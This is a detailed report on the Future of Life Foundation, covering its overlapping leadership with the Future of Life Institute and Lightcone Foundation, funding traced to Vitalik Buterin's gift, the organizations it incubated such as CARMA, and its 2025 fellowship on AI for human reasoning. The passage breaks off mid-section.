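# The Future of Life Foundation: starting new organizations for safe advanced AI

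## What the Future of Life Foundation is and who runs it

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) is a US charity in Campbell, California, that helps start new organizations. Its staff work out which organizations are missing from efforts to make advanced AI and other powerful technologies safe, look for founders, and give them money and practical help. FLF is a sister organization of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an older charity best known for its advocacy on the risks of AI. FLI's leaders set up FLF in 2022 and still run it.

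FLF calls its work incubation, a term from business start-ups. Anthony Aguirre, who heads both charities, told Daniel Filan (2025), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that incubation includes seed funding, finding the leaders, designing what the new institution will do and giving it operational support in its early days. An ordinary grantmaker waits for proposals and decides which to fund, whereas FLF intends to identify a gap that nobody is filling and then look for a founder. Its donation page, *Future of Life Foundation*, gives its primary focus as "determining what potential new organizations could add the most value" and then getting someone to found them and run them well. In the job advert *Project Development Lead*, FLF also mentions work that stops short of starting an organization, including inviting grant requests in priority areas, building early versions of products and running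 a fellowship.

### How FLF's job differs from FLI's

Five people founded FLI in March 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI funded early research grants in technical AI safety in 2015, and a large gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021 gave it an endowment. Since its open letter in early 2023 calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, FLI has argued more openly for particular policies.

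According to FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the two charities share a mission, but FLI does research, advocacy, storytelling, outreach and grantmaking, while FLF concentrates on incubating new organizations and major projects. FLI's people took part in the debate over the EU's AI Act and testified in the US Congress, and Aguirre told Filan that FLI wants mandatory licences for the most powerful AI systems.

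FLF's staff have also been involved in advocacy, by helping to set up a separate organization for it. In 2025 FLF advertised for a *Nonprofit Operations Manager & 501(c)(4) Specialist*, who would spend half of the job setting up Future of Life Action and Research (FLARE), a new body that FLF described in the advert as an advocacy organization. Both FLF and FLI are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which limits how much they may lobby. A 501(c)(4) organization such as FLARE can lobby much more freely.

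FLI is legally a supporting organization of FLF, although FLI is older and larger, with a staff of more than 20. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* quotes FLI's purpose from its tax filings as "to support the Future of Life Foundation". FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 say that it is not a private foundation because it qualifies under section 509(a)(3), which covers charities that count as public charities because they exist to support another named charity. This tax status does not mean that FLF directs FLI. In its first tax return, FLF named FLI as a related organization and answered that it did not control FLI.

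### A broad mission and a narrow practice

FLF's stated mission is to guide transformative technology so that it benefits life and avoids "extreme large-scale risks". Its donation page says this technology includes AI, nuclear technology, bioengineering, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. FLF sees large benefits in all of these, such as faster scientific discovery, better health and new sources of energy. The dangers that concern it include engineered viruses that cause pandemics far worse than COVID-19, nuclear war, and AI built into new kinds of weapons.

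Very little of FLF's work has ranged that widely, as its managers expected from early on. In *Founder Search and Recruitment Lead*, an advert from when FLF still called itself a new organization, they wrote that its "most significant focus" would probably be the risks of transformative AI and the governance needed to make AI beneficial. They listed biosecurity and nuclear technology only as areas the work "could include". In June 2026, when FLF advertised for a *Principal, Project Development*, it gave three narrower examples: AI-facilitated coordination, epistemic evaluations (roughly, tests of how well a system helps people reach the truth) and epistemic provenance infrastructure (ways to trace where a claim comes from). All three belong to what FLF calls AI for human reasoning, meaning AI tools that help people work out what is true, decide well and coordinate.

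The first organization that FLF fully launched, CARMA, also works on AI policy. One clear exception is Wise Ancestors, a project FLF took over from FLI, which is concerned with the extinction of nonhuman species. Aguirre called it "a little bit of a different angle" on extinction.

FLF's narrowing to AI follows a similar change at FLI. Aguirre told Filan that FLI had come to concentrate on AI because it was the danger approaching fastest, and that FLI now works on nuclear and biological risks mainly where they overlap with AI. Aguirre leads both charities, so it is unsurprising that FLF has the same focus. Money given to FLF for the nuclear or biological parts of its mission will most likely go to work on AI.

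### When it began, and how many people work there

Published accounts give different dates for FLF's beginning, mostly because they confuse its legal formation, its tax exemption and the start of its work. FLF gave 2022 as its year of formation in its first Form 990, the annual public tax return of a US charity. The charity-data site Siviq reproduces the form. The Internal Revenue Service recognized FLF as tax-exempt in January 2023. Holdings' *Future of Life Foundation*, another profile built on tax data, says the charity was "established in 2023", but that is the year of its tax exemption rather than its formation.

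FLF reported no employees, no spending and no working hours for any of its officers in 2022. It explained in the return that it had only received money, for research and operations that would begin in 2023.

FLF then grew slowly. When Aguirre spoke to Filan, in an interview published on 9 February 2025 but recorded earlier, FLF had "a staff of two, just recently doubled". In mid-2025 it was looking for the operations manager, partly to free its chief operating officer for strategy and project management. A year later it wanted two, three or more project leads at once and called this "a moment of growth". A July 2026 copy of the advert, *Principal*, listed three openings at $140,000 to $200,000 a year.

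In the 2026 advert, FLF still described itself as a small team. Its people are spread out, with a particular presence in the Bay Area. They include Oly Sourbut, who previously modelled and evaluated the risk of losing control of AI at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*, a profile from the AI safety research training programme MATS, lists Sourbut's priorities as raising humanity's collective intelligence, a manageable transition to a world of many AI agents, and defensive technology. Ben Goldhaber joined from FAR.AI, where he was director of FAR.Labs from mid-2023 to early 2025, according to its page *Ben Goldhaber*.

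FLF is not the legal employer of many people who work for it, so its headcount depends on who is included. Under the 2025 advert, recruits in the United States become employees of FLI, and recruits elsewhere work through Deel, a company that employs people on behalf of other organizations. FLI, FLF and FLARE also have agreements that let them share staff. The employee numbers in FLF's tax returns could therefore easily understate its size.

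### The people in charge

Max Tegmark was FLF's first president. Aguirre succeeded him on 30 October 2022 and has been president since. The first board had four voting members: Tegmark, Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn and Mihaela (Meia) Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married, according to the return.

Aguirre is a theoretical physicist and a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, though by his own account he works on FLI nearly full-time. He also started Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, at the same time as FLI and partly to serve it. He told Filan that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to FLI, since it rarely matters to a decision whether an event is 70% or 80% likely. He did value the work before forecasting, when people have to settle exactly what they want to know and turn it into questions with definite answers. FLF's programme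 on AI for human reasoning deals with much the same work.

Tegmark, an MIT professor, now chairs FLI. He has promoted research into AI systems that engineers could mathematically prove safe, with the aim of keeping even a system far more intelligent than humans under control. Chita-Tegmark was FLF's treasurer in 2022 and is secretary of FLI's board.

Tallinn brings money and connections as well as judgement. He was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, and he helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile for a conference in Singapore, adds that he sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, invests in start-ups and was once an investor director of the AI company DeepMind. In *Finances*, FLI says that its donors do not influence its positions, except for Tallinn, who has been on its board since it was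 founded.

Josh Jacobson, the chief operating officer, runs FLF from day to day. Aguirre named himself and Jacobson as the contacts for would-be founders. The project leads that FLF sought in 2026 would each be responsible for one or more areas, from the first plan to the choice of founder, and would report to the chief operating officer, so most of FLF's projects go through Jacobson.

The board appears not to have changed. Parse (2026), a company that compiles AI systems' answers about organizations, named the same four people in July 2026. This is weak evidence, since an AI system can easily repeat an old list. The evidence for Aguirre is stronger, because FLI confirmed his seat in its accounts for 2025.

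### One group, several boards

All four of FLF's founding directors also sit on FLI's board. FLI's *Our people* lists Krakovna as the only other board member. In a note to its 2025 accounts, FLI disclosed that Aguirre, its executive director, is also a director of seven other nonprofits: FLF, Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, FLARE, Lightcone Foundation, Wise Ancestors and Windfall Trust. Lightcone Foundation supplied nearly all of FLI's income that year. Wise Ancestors and Windfall Trust are projects in FLF's portfolio.

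This arrangement has practical advantages. People who already agree on a strategy do not have to negotiate one between institutions, and a project can move to whichever charity suits it, as Wise Ancestors did. A new organization can borrow an accountant or a communications team before it can afford its own. FLI pays wages and other costs on FLF's behalf and recovers the money later under cost-sharing agreements. At the end of 2025, FLF owed FLI $959,308 for these costs, and FLI owed FLF $430,343 for consulting fees that FLF had paid on FLI's behalf. The shared administrative support is valuable to FLF, which had two staff not long before.

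This overlap in leadership weakens oversight. Part of a board's job is to ask awkward questions, such as whether a project has failed and should close, or whether a sister charity is charging too much for its staff. Aguirre has roles on both sides when FLF deals with Wise Ancestors or Windfall Trust, and all of FLF's founding directors do when it deals with FLI.

FLF reported in 2022 that all four of its directors were independent, but Form 990 defines the term narrowly. Roughly, directors are independent if they take no significant pay from the charity or related organizations and do no business with it. A director who meets this definition can still help run the sister organization.

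Both charities have conflict-of-interest policies. FLF stated in its 2022 return that directors, officers and key employees agree when they join to follow its policy and disclose any conflicts, and that it regularly monitors and enforces the policy. FLI adopted its *Conflict of Interest Policy* on 24 February 2024. The policy is meant to protect FLI when it considers a transaction that might benefit "the private interest of an officer or director" or pay an insider more than a fair price. In 2025 FLI paid $333,185 in consulting fees to one board member and $470,826 through the payroll to one board member.

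Directors can have divided loyalties even when they gain nothing personally. For example, FLF could forgive a debt to FLI, or keep a weak project alive, without making any director richer. The usual remedy is for the conflicted director to step aside and let the others vote. That could work when FLF decides about Wise Ancestors, provided that the other three directors have no seat there. It cannot work between FLF and FLI as long as the founding four make up FLF's board, because nobody would be left to vote. Adding a director from outside FLI would fix this while keeping most of the speed and shared purpose that the overlap provides.

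## Where the money comes from

FLF started with a single grant of $25,025,000 from FLI in 2022. FLI's wealth came from a large cryptocurrency donation in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The largest known share of that donation went to Lightcone Foundation, a charity set up in 2022 with the same four directors as FLF. FLF's income and spending since 2022 are much harder to trace.

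### The Buterin gift

Buterin donated Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as an internet joke, to FLI. Before 2021 FLI had never received more than $3.3 million in a year. In 2021 it reported $670.5 million in contributions, according to ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of charity tax returns. Of this, $665.9 million came as non-cash gifts, according to Intellispect, which also compiles tax returns.

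FLI received less than the headline amount when it sold the donated assets. A charity generally records a gift of this kind at its market value when it receives it, and FLI reported a $123.6 million loss on asset sales in the same return. Based on those figures, the year's gifts were worth about $547 million to FLI, closer to $500 million than to the headline amount. FLI ended 2021 with four employees and net assets of $537.1 million.

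FLI calls the gift unconditional and says that Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. In March 2026 Buterin criticized FLI's turn towards political advocacy, and Aguirre replied. Because the gift was unconditional, Buterin has no control over how FLI, Lightcone or FLF spends the money.

### Where FLI's money went in 2022

By the end of 2022 FLI had $11.6 million left. In its *Statements of Financial Position*, FLI reported that during the year it granted $372.7 million to charitable organizations, lost $150.8 million on investments and spent $6.3 million on its own programmes and management. Grants account for about 70% of the fall, and investment losses for nearly all the rest.

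Kindora, a grant-search service, lists FLI grants of $162,587,667 to establish Lightcone and $25,025,000 to establish and fund FLF. It wrongly dates both to 2025. Lightcone and FLF reported receiving these exact amounts in their returns for 2022, which Siviq reproduces. Kindora's dates would put FLI's giving in 2025 at about $200 million, more than four times its total spending that year.

The public version of FLF's tax return does not name its donor, but the donor was almost certainly FLI, judging by FLI's description of its own grant for the same amount. FLF answered "no" to the question of whether a related organization had made it a gift, which looks like a mistake.

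These two grants leave about $185 million of the 2022 total. Three smaller grants on Kindora's list, worth $4.2 million together, also appear to date from 2022. The largest was $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation for its work on the "informational ecosystem". Kindora names no recipient for the other $181 million or so. It lists only recipients in the United States, so FLI may have sent the money abroad, but that is a guess. The unattributed amount is larger than Lightcone's founding grant and about seven times what FLF received, so any account of where Buterin's money went is badly incomplete.

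### How Lightcone Foundation works

Like FLI, Lightcone is legally a supporting organization of FLF. It listed FLF as its only beneficiary in its 2022 return. Its board overlaps with FLF's, which is one of the ways the law ties a supporting organization to the charity it supports.

Despite this, Lightcone can fund a wide range of other groups without giving FLF anything. In its tax return, it answered "yes" to a question about supporting organizations other than FLF, and explained that its grants served FLF's mission, which is the same as its own.

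In its first year, Lightcone made one grant, of $10 million, to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where it set up a donor-advised fund. The donor to such a fund gives money to a sponsoring charity and then recommends how to grant it. Siviq's copy of the return shows the whole $10 million as support for FLF. But FLF's only income that year was FLI's grant and $10,877 of investment income, so none of the $10 million reached FLF in 2022. The fund also makes the money harder to trace, because its later grants come from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Lightcone does not have to list them.

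Lightcone received $112.6 million of its founding grant as publicly traded securities. It had no employees or running costs in 2022. It finished the year with $147.7 million, after the $10 million grant and a fall in the value of its investments, and classified the full amount as subject to donor restrictions. FLF reported no restrictions on its $25 million.

Lightcone counted only one of the four directors as independent, whereas FLF counted all four. Lightcone's count is probably right, since FLI, a related organization, paid the other three in 2022: $466,421 to Tegmark, $391,144 to Aguirre and $91,827 to Chita-Tegmark. FLF reported no pay from related organizations for any of them.

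For the years after 2022, Kindora lists about $46 million in grants from Lightcone:

- $25.3 million to FLI
- $10.75 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation
- $8.0 million to the Improve the News Foundation
- $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation
- $40,000 to the Civil Liberties Foundation

The stated purpose of each of these grants is charitable work in support of FLF's mission, but FLF is not among the recipients. It could have received some of the money indirectly, through the donor-advised fund.

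Kindora dates all these grants to 2026, which is again wrong. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* record gifts of investments worth $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024. Kindora lists two grants from Lightcone to FLI for exactly those amounts, so its list most likely covers 2023 and 2024.

### An endowment that FLI no longer holds

FLI still describes Buterin's gift as partly an endowment. On its finances page, FLI says that individual and new donors gave $85,000 in 2024 and that it covered the rest of its spending "out of our endowment". But FLI started that year with only $1.2 million in net assets and spent $17.4 million. Lightcone's $21.05 million covered the difference.

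The table below gives FLI's figures for each year since the gift, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Gifts and grants received by FLI | Of which from Lightcone | Grants made by FLI | FLI's net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 0 | 372.7 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 4.25 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 21.05 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 4.3 |

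FLI now keeps little money of its own and receives what it needs from Lightcone each year. In 2025 Lightcone gave it $45,197,838, and FLI disclosed that one donor provided 99% of its income. All other donors together gave less than $37,000.

FLF's first money came from "the FLI endowment" in the sense that it came from Buterin's gift. Lightcone, a separate charity, now holds the reserves, and FLI no longer has a large fund that it can draw on for FLF.

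Kindora lists Lightcone's assets as $174.4 million, apparently at the end of 2024. This is more than Lightcone had two years earlier, even though it made grants in that time. FLI gave it another $6.5 million over the same period, and investment gains presumably account for most of the remaining growth. At the 2025 rate, grants to FLI alone would use up these assets in less than four years unless the investments kept growing or new donors contributed.

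### Why $25 million counted as half a million

FLF is a public charity for a different reason from Lightcone. It claims that status on the basis of broad public support, which it has to measure with a formula. A gift from a single donor generally counts only up to 2% of the charity's total support, so that one rich donor can't make a charity look widely supported.

Siviq's copy of FLF's 2022 return has the figures:

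1. FLF's total support was $25,035,877, made up of the $25,025,000 grant and $10,877 of investment income.
2. Two per cent of that total is $500,718, so this is all of the grant that counted as public support.
3. The other $24,524,282 of the grant did not count.

FLF's public support was therefore 2% of its total support. A second, unrelated donor giving $500,000 would have added almost as much public support as FLI's $25 million did.

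Small donations therefore matter more to FLF than their size suggests. They also matter to Lightcone and FLI, the larger charities, which have most of the money. Both are supporting organizations of FLF, which started with a single donor. A supporting organization normally needs the charity it supports to be a public charity in its own right, so the tax status of both depends on FLF's.

FLF accepts donations from the public, but there is little sign that they bring in much money. Impala, a company that sells data on charities and their funders, records $100,000 from Every.org, a website for donating to charities.

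### The claim that FLI gave FLF another $34 million

The Longterm Wiki entry *Future of Life Foundation (FLF)* lists $15.7 million in funding for 2023, which it attributes to an additional FLI grant, and has a similar listing of $18.1 million for 2024. If both figures were right, FLI would have given FLF nearly $59 million in three years.

These figures cannot be right if they are meant to be grants from FLI. FLI's grants to all charitable organizations totaled $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024. An earlier version of the 2023 accounts lists $9.9 million for that year, still well short of $15.7 million.

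The lists of individual grants also suggest that FLF received much less from FLI in 2023 and 2024 than claimed. Grantable counts 12 grants by FLI in 2024, worth $6.3 million, and 12 entries on Kindora's list add up to that amount. For 2023, Grantable counts four grants, and its total implies they were worth about $8.9 million. Only one set of four entries on Kindora's list fits: Lightcone, the Improve the News Foundation, the donation intermediary CAF America and The Future Society. FLF is in neither group. The grants missing from these lists come to about $0.3 million in 2023 and $1 million in 2024, so even if FLF received all of them, they would be a small fraction of the claimed amounts.

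Longterm Wiki's own fact-check of 31 March 2026 marks both figures "unverifiable". Their source contained only FLF's 2022 return, not those for 2023 or 2024. The amounts may still be real but attributed to the wrong donor. They might, for example, be FLF's income from all sources. Until someone produces a return that contains them, they are best left out of estimates of FLF's funding.

### What FLF has received and spent since 2022

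The public charity databases have no FLF return after 2022, the year before it began operating, so its total income, spending and grants for 2023 through 2025 are not established. The available evidence is indirect.

FLF may have other large donors. Impala's profile shows FLI's $25 million as 32% of FLF's recorded funding, which would put the total at about $78 million, with about $53 million from funders that the free version of the profile does not name. This evidence is weak, because the profile also lists FLI among FLF's funders in 2024, which conflicts with the lists of FLI's grants for that year and suggests that Impala misdated the founding grant. Impala may have made other errors, such as counting grants that Lightcone gave to others in support of FLF's mission.

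FLI's 2025 accounts make a new grant to FLF seem unlikely, but don't rule it out. FLI gave away $26.7 million that year and did not name the recipients. However, a large grant to FLF would normally appear in the note on dealings with related organizations, and that note discloses the money FLI received from Lightcone but mentions no grant to FLF.

The two charities' shared costs give some idea of how FLF has grown. Related organizations owed FLI $135,815 at the end of 2023, $551,333 a year later and $1,125,225 at the end of 2025. FLF owed 85% of the 2025 total, and its net debt was $528,965 after subtracting what FLI owed it. The increase fits with FLF's hiring in 2025, but we can't work out FLF's annual spending from these balances because they depend on how promptly each charity pays the other.

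The missing returns would resolve most of these questions, since they should show FLF's total income, what it paid its staff and contractors, and its larger grants to US organizations. In its 2022 return, FLF said it would supply publicly disclosable documents to anyone who asked in writing.

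## How FLF starts an organization, and what it has launched

FLF's staff look for gaps in the work on dangerous technologies, decide which new organizations should exist, find founders and support them through the launch. In an early advert for a founder recruiter, FLF said it hoped to help create about three to five organizations a year for five years, though it called this plan tentative.

FLF's clearest result so far is the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a research group. Two other organizations in its portfolio, Wise Ancestors and Windfall Trust, began at FLI.

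### Looking for gaps

FLF described the research step in another early advert, *Researcher (General)*. It wanted a generalist who would study AI governance, biosecurity, nuclear conflict, climate change, recovery after a global catastrophe, forecasting and new social institutions, and talk to experts about what was missing. FLF already had a preliminary list of ideas it liked, but they still needed a lot of investigation.

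Founders who bring their own ideas to a funder often know a field's problems first-hand, and a large pool of applicants will think of more ideas than a few researchers can. But applicants tend to propose work they would enjoy or expect a funder to like, so a dull but necessary job may attract nobody. Someone who surveys the whole field is more likely to notice it.

A gap may also exist because others have tried to fill it and failed, or because only a government or an AI company could do the work. A generalist covering everything from nuclear war to climate change could easily miss this. Another group may also fill the gap before FLF finishes its research. FLF's later plan to give each project lead one or more areas of their own should help with both problems.

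### Choosing which organizations should exist

Once FLF has a candidate idea, its researchers check whether it is feasible, estimate its likely impact and look for ways it could do harm. A new AI safety group could, for example, publish something useful to attackers or draw staff and donors away from a better group.

FLF could instead give small grants to several competing ideas and see which did well. That approach would rely less on forecasts of impact, which are mostly guesses in this field. Careful selection makes more sense when an organization would be expensive to start or could do damage if badly run. FLF has since done some experimenting, by building early versions of products and running a fellowship.

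FLF made these choices largely in private, at least at first. When Filan asked whether would-be founders could see a list of the organizations FLF wanted, Aguirre said there was "not a public list" and invited them to get in touch. A private list lets FLF drop weak ideas quietly, but it also prevents outsiders from pointing out that an idea has already failed elsewhere. A suitable founder with no connection to FLF may also never hear about the idea. By June 2026, FLF was naming some of its priority areas in job adverts.

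### Finding a founder

FLF planned to headhunt founders, whereas most incubators have founders apply. Its recruiter would learn the research behind an idea, identify people who could lead the new organization, and explain to them why they should. FLF offered $125,000 to $200,000 or more a year for the recruiter's job.

Candidate founders first had to turn FLF's research into a convincing proposal of their own. FLF would then provide "substantial runway", or enough money to operate for a good while.

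Headhunting is useful because the best person for a specialized role may be happy in another job and never think of applying. The main risk is that a recruited founder may lack commitment, losing interest when the work gets hard or wanting to do something different. Founders who arrive with their own idea have usually thought about it for years and will put up with a lot to make it work. Asking candidates for a proposal is a sensible safeguard, since someone who can't improve on FLF's research probably shouldn't run the organization.

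FLF wrote in the advert that it lacked the expertise in this kind of recruitment to know which activities would work. In 2025 it also tried something closer to the usual approach with its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, in which FLF set the theme and participants chose and planned their own projects.

### Supporting the launch

In the last step, FLF provides the seed funding and practical help that Aguirre described to Filan. FLF's researchers might also mentor the founders, and FLI sometimes helps with media production for the organizations it works with.

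This kind of help is most useful to scientists and policy experts who have never run a payroll or hired anyone. A plain grant would leave them more independent and take less of FLF's time. FLF has a small team, so it can closely support only a few organizations at once.

Close involvement also makes it harder for FLF to judge the results. If FLF has picked the idea, the founder and the design, closing the organization means admitting that its choices were wrong. An outside review after a year or two would be a useful check. Because FLF's tax returns are missing, it is unclear how much money each organization has received.

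### CARMA, the first full launch

Aguirre told Filan that FLF had "sort of fully launched" one organization, CARMA, which he described as "a technical AI policy shop". CARMA says its mission is to lower the risks that transformative AI poses to society and the environment by doing research and advocating for it. It favours several layers of protection because it doesn't expect any single measure to be enough.

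Richard Mallah founded and leads CARMA. According to CARMA, he joined FLI in 2014 and still works there part-time as its principal AI safety strategist. He headed risk management systems at the asset manager BlackRock during the financial crisis. FLF's first founder therefore came from its sister organization. He was a safe choice because FLI's leaders had known his work for years, but his appointment is little evidence of whether FLF can recruit strangers.

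CARMA is legally a project of Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that houses projects without their own charitable status, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. This lets a new group start work quickly, but a sponsored project normally has no tax return of its own, so outsiders can't easily see CARMA's budget.

CARMA's 2024 staff page lists 12 people, including Mallah and an executive assistant. At least half also worked or studied elsewhere, so the group was smaller than a full-time staff of 12. One team assesses risks from AI systems. Another works on defending society, which includes studying whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and a third studies competition between states and companies. CARMA's three advisers are Aguirre, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, and Shezaad Dastoor, who works on digital technology for UN peacekeeping.

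### CARMA's method for estimating AI risk

CARMA's risk assessment team has adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Engineers use it to work out which sequences of events could lead to a disaster, then estimate how likely each is and how much harm it would do. At a nuclear plant, for example, they look for sequences that could damage the reactor core and add protection at the critical points.

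*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs something similar because the usual safety tests leave too much out. Testers can show that a system has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, since they may have failed to bring it out. Assessors also tend to keep different kinds of tests separate and often don't write down their assumptions.

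The engineering method does not transfer directly to AI. Nobody can yet divide a modern AI system into parts and combine their failure rates, as engineers do with the generators, transformers and breakers of a power grid. There is also little history of failures to learn from, and an AI system may find ways to cause harm that its designers never considered.

CARMA's version works roughly as follows:

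1. The assessors go through four aspects of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (the tools, inputs and surroundings that let it act), and the parts of the world it could affect. CARMA's taxonomy divides these aspects into smaller groups and finally into individual hazards. The assessors add any hazards specific to the system.
2. They take each aspect in turn and ask what harm would become possible if it reached the highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. It might show, for instance, how well a system would have to coordinate its reasoning before it could manipulate people in sophisticated ways.
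3. They consider harm from competence as well as from mistakes. A system could carry out a harmful plan very well, or it could fail at something useful. It could also do both at once, by planning skilfully while misunderstanding the side effects.
4. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm for individuals, society or the natural world, including how the harm could spread or grow.
5. They place each scenario in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, with the help of reference tables, and write down their evidence and doubts. The bands are wide, often a factor of ten, because precise probabilities would be guesswork.
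6. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the whole system.

In the first step, assessors can borrow hazards from other fields. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of phishing, which appears in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyberattack techniques. An assessor could adapt it into a scenario where an AI system writes deceptive messages for particular targets, and file that scenario under the system's knowledge of psychology.

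The method's main strength is that it makes people write down their reasoning, so a critic who disagrees with the final score can find and challenge the assumption behind it. The method covers many kinds of harm, but in less depth. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Its main weakness is that the estimates depend on judgement. An engineer can compare a predicted failure rate with years of records from similar equipment, but no such records exist for an AI system manipulating a population. Wisakanto and colleagues criticize AI companies' safety policies for sorting complicated risks into coarse categories. Their own bands are also coarse, although they have defined sizes and apply to specific scenarios. The taxonomy's categories overlap on purpose, to avoid missing hazards, so assessors have to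 take care not to count the same harm twice.

A good test would be to have several teams assess the same AI system separately. If their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, the report card would be little help in deciding whether to release the system, though the written reasoning could still be valuable.

CARMA offers the workbook to AI developers, evaluators and regulators. FLF started CARMA to reduce risk, and for that purpose, whether these groups adopt the workbook matters more than the paper itself.

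### Wise Ancestors, taken over from FLI

Wise Ancestors preserves the genetic information of threatened species. The idea came from Aguirre and David Haussler, scientific director of the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute, according to the university's *Genomics Institute faculty and staff help create non-profit to center Indigenous Knowledge* (2024). They worried that each extinction would erase millions of years of evolution. Haussler then recruited Ann Pace, who had worked with him for more than 20 years, as executive director. She was retiring from the university when he asked her, according to Press Banner, a local newspaper.

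As in FLF's method, the idea came before the leader, but Haussler and Aguirre found the gap and FLI paid for the early work. FLI published a grant of $1,113,685 in August 2023 (FLI, *Wise Ancestors*, 2023) and, in April 2024, another of $106,000 for a pilot (FLI, *Wise Ancestors*, 2024). FLF took over the project later.

Wise Ancestors organizes its work into "Conservation Challenges", each usually about one species. A challenge combines genome sequencing, biobanking (storing biological samples for later use) and money for a conservation project led by Indigenous or other local people. Donors contribute through a website, and scientists and laboratories apply for paid parts of the work. Wise Ancestors also asks local communities what should happen to the data, including whether to put it in a public database.

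The first challenges covered the Bermuda cedar and two South American birds. In December 2025 BioQuest, a Bermudian organization, announced a draft genome of the cedar, produced with funding from Wise Ancestors and two companies. Bernews' *BioQuest Drafts Bermuda Cedar Genome* (2025) gives its length as 11.75 billion bases (the letters of the genetic code), about four times that of the human genome.

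BioQuest took its sample from a tree that Winston Churchill planted in January 1942, before an insect infestation killed about 90% of the native cedars. Bermudians later brought in foreign junipers, which interbred with the survivors. Next, Wise Ancestors and BioQuest want to gather the data for a genetic test that distinguishes native trees from hybrids. At the time of the announcement, they had raised 23% of the money for it.

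The team first planned to sequence as many species as possible. They realized early on that a genome alone will not save a species, so they added biobanking and local conservation. The cedar genome could still be useful fairly soon, because conservationists need to know which trees to propagate.

This project fits FLF's broad mission to benefit life. Another argument for it is that stored biological material could help humanity recover from a global catastrophe, which Pace discusses in the FLI podcast episode *Ann Pace on using Biobanking and Genomic Sequencing to Conserve Biodiversity* (2025). But the project has very little to do with AI, and donors who support FLF for its AI work should know that some of its effort has gone elsewhere.

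### Windfall Trust, which FLI developed

Windfall Trust works on the economic effects of AI. FLI did the early research and described the original idea in *The Windfall Trust*. AI companies would promise to share their profits if these became enormous, for example equal to 1% of the world's economic output. The money would go into a fund that belongs to everyone on Earth and pays out an income, starting with the poorest people.

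In late 2024 FLI was turning the Windfall Trust project into a separate nonprofit. Anna Yelizarova led the project at FLI, where she also helped with nonprofit incubation, according to FLI's *Anna Yelizarova*. FLF's contribution is unclear. Windfall Trust is in FLF's portfolio and the two share a director, but FLI appears to have chosen the idea and done most of the early design.

The organization has since changed direction. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and societies prepare. Brown, its founder and chief executive, previously spent two decades working on government and technology and was the first executive director of the Centre for Public Impact in London.

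In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, Windfall Trust presents a collection of policy proposals for dealing with job losses and longer-term economic change. It also intends to help countries draw up their own plans. The trust still wants the gains from AI to be widely shared, but it now focuses on government policy rather than building a global fund.

If FLI recruited Brown for the existing project, Windfall Trust is a good example of how a founder may greatly change an idea that an institution chose first. The change could well be an improvement here, since governments can use policy advice now, whereas the fund depends on AI companies making promises and then earning extraordinary profits.

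### The tally in December 2026

The table includes a fourth organization, FLARE, the advocacy body that FLF's staff helped set up. FLARE existed by the end of 2025, when it owed FLI $2,883 for shared costs. As a sister organization of FLF, it is a weaker example of incubation than CARMA.

| FLF's role | Organization | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Created | CARMA | 1 |
| Took over | Wise Ancestors, from FLI | 1 |
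| Role unclear, early work at FLI | Windfall Trust | 1 |
| Helped set up as a sister organization | FLARE | 1 |
| Only funded | None identified | 0 |

FLF began operating in 2023. At three to five organizations a year, it would have helped create 12 to 20 by the end of 2026. It has created one by a strict count and four by a generous one. The early adverts are undated, so the five-year period may have started later, but even a 2024 start would imply 9 to 15. Any organizations from the 2025 fellowship would add to the total, and FLF's missing tax returns could show others that it only funded.

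## The 2025 fellowship on AI for human reasoning

From 14 July to 3 October 2025, FLF paid a group of researchers and builders to work on AI for human reasoning. One reported project was a bot that writes fact-checks on the social network X. AI writers now produce about half of the fact-checks that readers see there. FLF later supported several of the 2025 projects and ran a prize competition in the same field in 2026.

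### Why FLF chose this field

When FLF announced the fellowship in May 2025, it wrote that the work "could be decisive in averting existential risk". Its argument has three steps:

1. Advanced AI will bring high stakes and rapid change. Leaders may misunderstand what is happening or fail to act together, and so steer the world into a sudden or gradual catastrophe.
2. AI can also supply tools that help. They could let people keep track of events, make decisions they stand behind and act in step with others.
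3. Few people have had time to take this possibility seriously. Without deliberate effort, the tools may arrive too late or in a poor form.

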